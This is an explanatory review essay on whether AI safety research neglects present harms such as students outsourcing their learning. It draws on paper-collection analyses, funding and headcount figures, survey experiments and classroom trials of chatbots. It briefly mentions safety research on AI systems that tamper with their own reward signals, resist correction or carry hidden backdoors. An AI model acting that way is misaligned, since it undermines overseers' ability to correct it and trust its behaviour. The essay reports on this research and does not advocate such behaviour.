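The larger source on the content of the two fields is *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Carnegie Mellon University. The paper's ethics collection holds all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, since both began in 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The laboratories include Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The collection ends in July 2025.

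A language model rated each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Treating scores below 3 as low gives four groups:

- disengagement, low on both scales: 95.4% of papers;
- compartmentalised coexistence, which puts the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements: 72 papers;
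- critical bridging, high on both scales: 59 papers;
- radical confrontation, which discusses the other field mainly to reject it: 32 papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics. But the model could rate a paper as disengaged without any such refusal. A paper on how to stop a robot arm safely, for example, counts as disengaged if it doesn't discuss AI ethics, and most such papers have no reason to. Many disengaged papers do at least mention the other field. Across the whole collection, 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers mention the other field somewhere.

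The division of the other 163 papers is also less certain than the total. The researchers rated 272 papers themselves to check the model. At first they agreed with it only moderately, with scores of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher scores are not an independent check on the model.

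Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics and six from safety. One of the ethics papers makes the distraction claim, that attention to future existential threats obscures the harm present systems have already done. This accusation is common in newspapers and open letters but rare at the ethics field's own conferences, where confrontational papers of any kind make up about 1.5% of the total. Safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to discuss the two fields' concerns side by side. Even within the 163 papers, authors seldom call a particular risk overblown or a particular remedy bad. They endorse what they discuss 71% of the time and contest it 1.4% of the time.

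The fields overlap most often on values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with resistance to attack, while a fifth of disengaged papers do. If both fields ever took up education outsourcing, it would probably be through this work on values, because outsourcing raises the question of which of a student's wishes an assistant should follow.

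### "Lack of education"

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the words that appear in one collection but almost never in the other. They report that only the ethics papers deal with racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition, the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision, and "lack of education". Only the safety papers use words for catastrophic risk, technical bugs, hidden backdoors and errors on inputs unlike the training data.

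The phrase "lack of education" does not prove that AI ethics studies schooling and AI safety ignores it. The phrase rests on word counts, and social scientists use the word "education" whenever they describe who answered a survey. The paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite for this risk, *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025), is not a study of what students lose through AI. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues asked 197 people whether ten uses of AI should be developed, and "education" in the paper mostly means the respondents' own schooling or the qualification that a job requires, from lawyer to telemarketer. One of the ten uses is an AI that teaches in an elementary school, and the introduction has a sentence warning that students may rely too much on educational AI.

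One citation proves little, especially as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh picked their example papers at random. Their list of risks is stronger evidence. They drew up 60 categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, and one of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three. No category in either list is about students, schools or lost learning. The nearest ones are these, with the most common ethics category for comparison:

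| Risk category | List | Times assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decision-making | Ethics | 843 |
| Accumulative systemic risks | Safety | 114 |
| Too little or too much trust in AI systems | Ethics | 105 |
| Erosion of a community's shared knowledge | Ethics | 85 |
| Emotional dependency on AI | Ethics | 17 |
| Deskilling and over-automation | Ethics | 9 |
| Psychosis or suicidal ideation triggered by AI | Ethics | 5 |
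| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Safety | 5 |

A topic didn't need many papers to get its own category. Several categories were assigned only once, and one, on AI and incitement to violence, was never assigned. A visible cluster of papers on students in either collection would very likely have been given a category too. A few such papers may be filed under trust, where cognitive surrender would also go. So ethics researchers do study people who accept a machine's answer too readily, but apparently not often in classrooms.

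So the critics' own field had hardly taken up education outsourcing by the middle of 2025. Public commentators also began to stress lost learning only late that year. This lack of research weakens the version of the neglect claim in which ethics researchers study the harms that safety researchers overlook, but not the simpler version, that safety researchers publish very little on learning.

The absence of these harms from the safety papers is the weaker of the two findings because of how the papers were selected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included every paper from the ethics conferences, but for safety they kept the rules of their earlier collection, which exclude papers that apply to only one domain and offer no wider lesson. Those rules could easily exclude a study of how a chatbot affects algebra homework. Some safety researchers may have written such papers that the collection left out,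 though a large body of work would probably have appeared somewhere in the laboratories' output.

### Ordinary engineering problems

The earlier collection comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review that challenges the view that safety researchers are preoccupied with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords included a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed up the references of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of almost 2,800 results.

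They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The next largest groups deal with the difficulty of monitoring what a system is doing and with mistakes in specifying what it should do. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, covers systems that tamper with their own reward signals or resist correction, and includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. On this evidence, most peer-reviewed safety research is about making current systems work reliably.

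How far this answers the critics depends on who counts as a safety researcher. A search for "robust" brings in people who make image classifiers less sensitive to noise and may never have thought of themselves as part of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out most work that had not been peer reviewed, as well as online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. Both choices make the field look more like ordinary engineering than it would if the count started from organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so it could hardly have found much on students who use the chatbot.

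Research on present AI systems doesn't always address present harms. A paper about mislabelled data deals with a technical fault that exists today, but students can outsource their learning to an AI that is working properly. Critics who worry about that harm can fairly say that almost none of the field's published work addresses it, even though defenders are also right that most of the work is about today's AI.

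The subject matter of safety papers seems to be changing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a program to convert the text of safety and ethics papers into numbers, then measured how similar the two groups were in each year. The groups have grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. The researchers warn that this may partly reflect style, because more scientists now write with AI tools that make their prose sound the same.

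### Headcount and money

The usual figure for how many people work in AI safety comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It estimates a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.) The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 300 were technical. Some of the growth may come from more thorough counting. When a reader listed organisations missing from the 2025 post, the author had not come across them and promised to add them.

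The count covers organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups, according to *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page that uses it. The page also quotes 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which estimates that "several thousand" people work on major AI risks. That estimate is much larger because it includes researchers at the big AI companies and in universities. Roytburg and Miller's collection is broader still, with 9,634 authors who published only safety papers over about six years. Many of them wrote a single paper and may have spent most of their time on other work.

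The neglect claim implies a different tradeoff depending on how the field is counted. If the field is 1,100 people, moving a tenth of them to education would produce 110 researchers there and noticeably reduce work on containing AI systems. If it is all 9,634 authors, many already work on topics unrelated to extinction, and moving a tenth could take almost nothing from catastrophe research.

Funding is harder to add up because each funder describes its work differently. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them over five months. That figure covers one programme at one foundation and excludes safety spending by AI companies and governments.

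Funding for work on present harms includes a pledge of $500 million over five years from Humanity AI, a coalition that ten American foundations launched in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network lead the coalition, which will fund work on how AI affects people in five areas, including education. The pledge averages $100 million a year, but it covers many kinds of grants, and research on what students learn will get only part of the education share. Universities and public education agencies also pay for research on AI in education, from budgets that neither figure includes.

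These sums are too different to show which agenda has more money. But funders did not abandon present harms after the extinction warnings of 2023, since a group of large foundations committed half a billion dollars to work on them two and a half years later. This counts against the strongest form of the claim that the extinction agenda takes money from present harms. A weaker form could still be true, because the pledge might have been bigger or come sooner if extinction had never been in the news. To establish that, a critic would need to find a funder who moved money from present harms to extinction risk, or who turned down a proposal on present harms because they had already spent the budget on safety.

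The claim that safety draws talent away from ethics is in a similar position. It assumes that some people could work in either field, so a complete split between the two would weaken this part of the critics' case. Many researchers have published in both, which shows that there is a shared pool but not which way people are moving. A researcher who writes one paper in each field has not been lost to either. Career histories would be better evidence of movement than co-authorship at a single point in time.

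Some people close to the safety field have noticed the gap in education. In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, JamesN calls the raising and teaching of the next generation "a significant blind spot" and asks whether anyone is "seriously funding or working on" it. One person's question is weak evidence of what funders do. He also differs from the critics in valuing education partly because it protects the work on preventing catastrophe. He fears that young people whose skills have lost their economic value will become disenfranchised, and that the resulting unrest would make it harder to manage AI safely.

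Even if safety researchers do little work on learning, education researchers, psychologists and economists have been running classroom trials with chatbots, and there is a journal called *Computers and Education: Artificial Intelligence*. None of these researchers would appear in a count of safety organisations, and few would appear at the two ethics conferences. But their work still counts when judging neglectedness, meaning how little work a problem receives from all fields relative to its size.

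On that measure, lost learning is almost certainly less neglected than the safety records suggest. Few of the people studying it can retrain a chatbot, so the shortage may be worst among people who understand how students learn and also work on the models students use. AI companies employ some people who study present harms, but a headcount of the safety field doesn't separate them from colleagues who work on containment.

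## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about biased hiring software or AI in schools, which records of papers and grants can't show. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. The experiments are good evidence about what individual readers believe, but critics are often worried about newspapers, legislatures and funders, which the experiments did not test.

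### Three survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first study, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The next, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the last, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

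Three of the four groups read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, but the question mixed capability with likelihood, so the answers are hard to interpret. In the second, they separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

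Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. With that many tests, a few are likely to look significant by luck, so they also report adjusted p-values, which allow for the number of tests. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. These are the effects of reading existential-risk headlines:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
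|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
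| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, and the one from the first study is clearly significant. In that study, reading about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing ordinary harm. This fits the view that worries about AI reinforce one another. However, the effect was smaller in the third study and no longer significant after adjustment.

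The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks, which is not quite significant after adjustment. This fits the distraction claim, and it is plausible that a biased hiring system may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the third study found a small rise instead. That result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement, rather than only one of each kind as in the second study. However, half of the second study's participants were British and none of the third's were, so British readers may have reacted differently.

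The third study was large enough for its null result to suggest that any distraction these headlines caused among Americans was small. Its estimates and p-values imply 95% confidence intervals that exclude a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point ratings of immediate risks. But the headlines were a mild treatment, since they raised the perceived capability for existential harm by only 0.31 points on the same scale.

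Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though anyone who took the question literally would presumably rate a threat to humanity well above job losses or misinformation. The impact ratings may therefore measure a general sense of seriousness. If so, they are weak evidence of how people would trade one harm against the other.

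### What the experiments leave out

Reading five headlines in a survey is very little exposure to the extinction debate. By 2024 all the participants, including the control group, had also been exposed to a year of real coverage. If that coverage had already drawn their attention away from present harms, it would have affected every group equally, and the experiments would not have detected the effect.

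The control group also makes the test easier to pass. An editor who runs a story about extinction usually runs it in place of another story, perhaps one about chatbots in schools, so the relevant comparison for that editor is between readers of the two stories. Suppose a story about schools would raise concern about schools by half a point, and a story about extinction would leave it unchanged. The extinction story then has no effect compared with reading nothing, but it leaves concern about schools half a point lower than the story it replaced would have.

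Alexander summarises this version of the distraction claim as the theory that newspaper space given to extinction leaves less for plagiarism and water use. His evidence that company leaders are sincere doesn't answer it, because a sincere warning takes up as much space as a cynical one. Legislative time, researchers' careers and foundation budgets are also limited, so people have to choose between risks. Survey participants who rate each risk on its own scale don't have to choose, because they can give every risk a high score.

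Hoes states the conclusion more carefully than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. That is a fair reading of the data. The immediate risks in the experiments were mainly bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so applying the result to worries about children or learning requires a further assumption.

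### Searches, laws and grants

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, examined whether attention to existential risk had reduced attention or resources for present harms. He looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of prominent critics, and grants to organisations that work on present harms. He concluded that it probably had not so far, but described each piece of evidence as weak on its own.

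On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order and to bills in Congress on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights. But he counted Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as some evidence of crowding out, even though the organisers explained that other international processes were already handling present harms. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, rights and fairness.

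The grants he found were mostly encouraging. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The league's 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. The foundation also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, run by Timnit Gebru, a critic of the pause letter. The institute's previous grant, in 2021, had been $1 million over three years, so the annual amount rose by about two-thirds. Because foundations can take months to decide, some of this money may reflect priorities set before the warnings of spring 2023.

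Grunewald built a statistical model of searches meant to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. He applied it to 14 topics, including algorithmic bias and the names of leading critics. For ten of them, he could not distinguish the effect of interest in existential risk from zero. The estimated effect was positive for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and negative for copyright and for "AI ethics" as a search topic.

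The raw trends often run opposite to the model's estimates. After the warnings of 2023, searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations, more than those for any other topic, yet in the model, interest in existential risk reduced them. Searches for Bender fell slightly, although the estimated effect on them is the most positive of all. The raw trend in a topic's searches therefore doesn't show whether interest in existential risk raised or lowered them.

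Grunewald's model can reveal these hidden effects only if nothing it leaves out affects both kinds of search. Biden's order is an obvious problem, because it covered both catastrophic risks and bias and could have led people to look up both. A news story about one of the critics attacking the pause letter would be a problem for the same reason. Grunewald acknowledged that the model was probably missing such influences.

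The indicators have since moved in different directions. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its provisions on both kinds of risk, so the loss is hard to blame on talk of extinction. Philanthropic support grew later that year, when ten foundations pledged $500 million. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public hardly ever searched for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

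If so few people were looking up extinction before 2026, it probably didn't take much public attention from anything else in that period. The jump in August 2025 suggests that news about a present harm can make people interested in regulating AI, although this too is only a raw trend. The debate of September 2026 would allow a better test. Jacob Coxon's resignation post has a known date, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that within two days the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Researchers could count news stories about AI in schools before and after that week, and compare countries where the warnings got a lot of coverage with countries where they didn't.

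### Which messages move people

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know how to get the public to demand rules for AI. They work for advocacy, communications and policy organisations, and they take existential risk seriously. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

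They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most compelling and the least compelling. A message gets a high score if people often pick it as most compelling and rarely as least compelling. Because participants have to choose, they can't rate every message highly, as participants could in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi.

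Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also scored very well. All three messages about children scored similarly, so the subject seems to matter more than the wording. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was lowest or second-lowest in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

When people have to choose between messages, they choose the ones about concrete harms. That counts against the idea that talk of extinction crowds those harms out of the public's mind. But the method measures only relative appeal, so the existential-risk messages might still persuade many people, just fewer than the others. Picking a message in a survey also takes much less effort than contacting a representative. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to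 them to retrain. This makes children look like a more promising subject for a campaign, even though jobs scored higher.

One of the paper's explanations for the result is that people avoid reminders of death. This doesn't fit the scores very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death and did moderately well. Focus groups also repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died when they talked about children. A better explanation, also from the paper, seems to be that people engage with risks they can connect to their own lives. Parents can imagine a child who confides in a chatbot more easily than they can imagine a superintelligence.

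Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that safety advocates should campaign on jobs, children and relationships, and that the resulting pressure for regulation will help with catastrophic risks too. The choice of campaign issues follows from their data, but the predicted effect on catastrophic risks is a guess about politics. Parents who are angry about companion chatbots may want age limits, which a legislature can pass without addressing how companies contain their most capable models. Advocates would do better to look for demands that address both present harms and catastrophic risks, such as liability for developers or independent testing, and to check whether those still appeal to people who joined because of their children.

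Safety groups also risk some of their credibility if they campaign on children's deaths mainly to win support for rules on superintelligence, because critics will have a new reason to say that they don't really care about present harms. The groups could answer this more easily if they also did useful work on those harms. Learning might attract less support than the word "children" suggests, since the test had no separate theme for education and the cases that moved the focus groups were suicides.

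### What researchers and the public believe

Among AI researchers, concern about extinction exists alongside concern about nearer harms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. More than half of the researchers thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

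Grace's research project repeated the survey in 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results. Alexander relied on this survey when he argued that companies did not invent the fear of extinction. In both years the respondents had published at leading AI conferences, and they were a much wider group than the AI safety field. The totals can't show whether the same people hold both worries, but nothing in them suggests that the profession has dropped one for the other.

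The extinction figures are also disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that it is a serious possibility. Wording also affects the answers. In the 2022 survey, the typical estimate for extinction was twice as high when the question specified loss of control, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, perhaps partly because the 2022 write-up was terse. Her surveys are good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

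Researchers have since come to support stronger measures. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

The public also worries about both kinds of risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's post, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, and more of them expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to hurt people. They also feared for jobs and wanted companies to slow development but not stop it.

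These results are what one would expect if extinction talk adds to other worries about AI, but they aren't proof, because a single poll has no earlier measurement to compare with. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a change over time, but general concern about AI could rise while concern about a particular harm, such as lost learning, stayed the same. In the same poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

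The high levels of concern found in polls also depend on the questions asked. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five recent surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one, but the shares vary with the answer options. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). None of these questions required people to rank AI against other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues examined this in five countries in June 2025 and found that the public put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

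Few polls ask about thinking and learning, but Elon University researchers did so in a survey of American adults in May 2026, before the September warnings. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 55% were not confident that people will keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were confident. Among people who use chatbots, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Asking the same questions again after Coxon's post would show whether worry about thinking fell, held steady or rose once extinction was in the news.

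## Controlled experiments on learning

Polls show that many people fear losing the ability to think for themselves, but not whether AI is causing such a loss. To find out, researchers have to test people who used AI and similar people who didn't, without letting either group use it during the test, and compare the results. Most of these studies are randomised trials, in which researchers assign people or classes to a treatment by chance so that they can attribute later differences to it. The trials give critics good reason to worry about students who let AI do their exercises. But some students learned more with AI than without it, and few trials lasted longer than a term.

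### How help can reduce learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task now, from learning, which is what they can do later on their own. The two can move in opposite directions. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the idea of "desirable difficulties", challenges that lower a student's results during practice but improve what she remembers and can apply later. Trying to recall a formula before looking it up is one example. If a chatbot supplies the formula, she finishes the exercise sooner but doesn't try to recall it.

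Not all effort is useful, though. A beginner who spends twenty minutes looking for a missing bracket may learn little about programming, and an assistant that finds it leaves more time for the ideas. So the theory predicts that AI will harm or help learning depending on which effort it removes. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies have repeatedly found that AI can raise immediate performance while leaving later unassisted ability the same or lower, and that the outcome varies a great deal with how people use it.

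### Practising with a chatbot

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), involved nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. It ran over four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

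The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups, which differed only in what students could use during the practice period. The control group had the textbook and course notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model. The researchers instructed GPT Tutor to give hints without revealing the answer, and gave it the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

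These are the average scores, with each estimated effect added to the control group's average:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, relative to the control group. The exam scores fell by about five points out of 100, which sounds large as a percentage partly because the exam was hard and everyone's score was low. The fall equals 0.19 standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread that lets researchers compare effects across different tests. It would move a median student to about the 42nd percentile. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about one point to nearly ten.

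GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and its safeguards removed the harm to learning, but its students did no better on the exam than students who'd had only a textbook. The GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less, though they had, and the GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. A survey that asks students whether AI helps them learn could therefore overstate the benefit.

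Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT Base did harm mainly because students used it as a "crutch". The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Its wrong answers could also have done harm, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it each practice problem ten times. These errors lowered practice scores a lot but had little further effect on the matching exam problems.

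That is probably right, but the data leave some doubt. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on problems the chatbot always solved correctly was 3.5 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in both having the answer and withholding it. A newer model that rarely gets school maths wrong would mislead fewer students but be easier to copy from, and another trial would be needed to show which effect is larger.

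*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which adults who already knew how to program showed a larger loss. Shen did the work on a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin is a researcher. They asked 52 regular Python users to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library in at most 35 minutes. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

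The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. (The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference is about 0.74 standard deviations, although with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which fits the idea that they learned from doing so.

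Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
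| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Half of these people scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But they chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are very small. Someone who is curious about how a library works will probably ask more questions and also do better on a quiz, whether or not the questions help. The table suggests how students might use AI without learning much less, but a trial would have to assign these ways of working randomly to show that they make the difference.

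In the first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings in the second, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for cheating. Experiments that don't check may underestimate the effect of AI, because some people in the control group are using it too.

The researchers ran the trial partly out of concern for AI safety. Engineers who can't read or debug code can't supervise the systems that write it for them, so losing those skills could make AI harder to oversee. On this argument, lost learning among some workers is a problem for safety research even if the field's only aim is to prevent catastrophe. The argument applies more directly to programmers than to schoolchildren, most of whom will never supervise an advanced AI system.

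### An AI tutor in ordinary courses

The Turkish sessions gave a chatbot to every student in the treated classes. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, studied a chatbot that the University of Maryland added to course websites for students to use if they chose. The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get the tutor. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

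In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower with the tutor, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 SD, but this estimate met only a looser standard of statistical significance. Participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments fell by 0.90 SD, and students visited the course site on fewer days. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

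These are very large effects for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access opened the tutor, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. Most courses had essentially no use. Few instructors turned on the mode that guides students towards an answer, and only two still had it on at the end of term. Bartanen calls many of the paper's main claims "at best, unsupported and, at worst, just plain wrong".

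Some arithmetic supports him. If the tutor had lowered grades only for the students who used it, an average fall of 0.29 SD across all students would mean a fall of about 1.9 SD for each user. That would move a median student down to about the 3rd percentile, which isn't credible for a chatbot that many users opened once.

So if the effect is real, it must have reached students who never used the tutor. An instructor who promotes a course chatbot might make students think AI is welcome, and they might then use ChatGPT instead. Liu and colleagues ask readers to consider the wider AI environment. The result could also be due to chance. Grades depend on how strictly an instructor marks, and online participation depends on how much the instructor asks for. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual ones could shift the averages considerably, and statistical corrections for this are less reliable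 with so few instructors.

Despite its size, the trial is therefore weaker evidence that AI tutoring damages learning than that a university can't expect much from simply making a chatbot available. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while 11.3% involved practice or preparing for a test. Only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

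### Cognitive surrender and "cognitive debt"

Students who accept a chatbot's wrong answer during practice may be showing cognitive surrender. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured this behaviour in three experiments with 1,372 people. The experiments come from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, though Marcetic's Jacobin article credits the idea to MIT. Participants answered puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

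GIPA's *The research synthesis* (2026), a summary of about fifty papers and essays on AI and education, describes an experiment in which people solving puzzles could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Their confidence rose even when the AI had misled them. Time pressure and rewards for correct answers didn't eliminate the effect, which was strongest in people who trusted AI more and were less inclined to think analytically.

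These results show that people often adopt an AI's answer without much checking, but not that doing so is foolish. Because accuracy rose 25 points when the assistant was right and fell 15 when it was wrong, access improves average accuracy as long as the assistant is right more than about 38% of the time. The danger is greatest when an error could do serious harm, as nearly happened with the US special operations analyst whose chatbot invented weapons components. Shaw and Nave measured people's answers while they had access to the AI, not what they could do afterwards. A student who adopts AI answers this way may learn less, but showing that requires a later test without AI.

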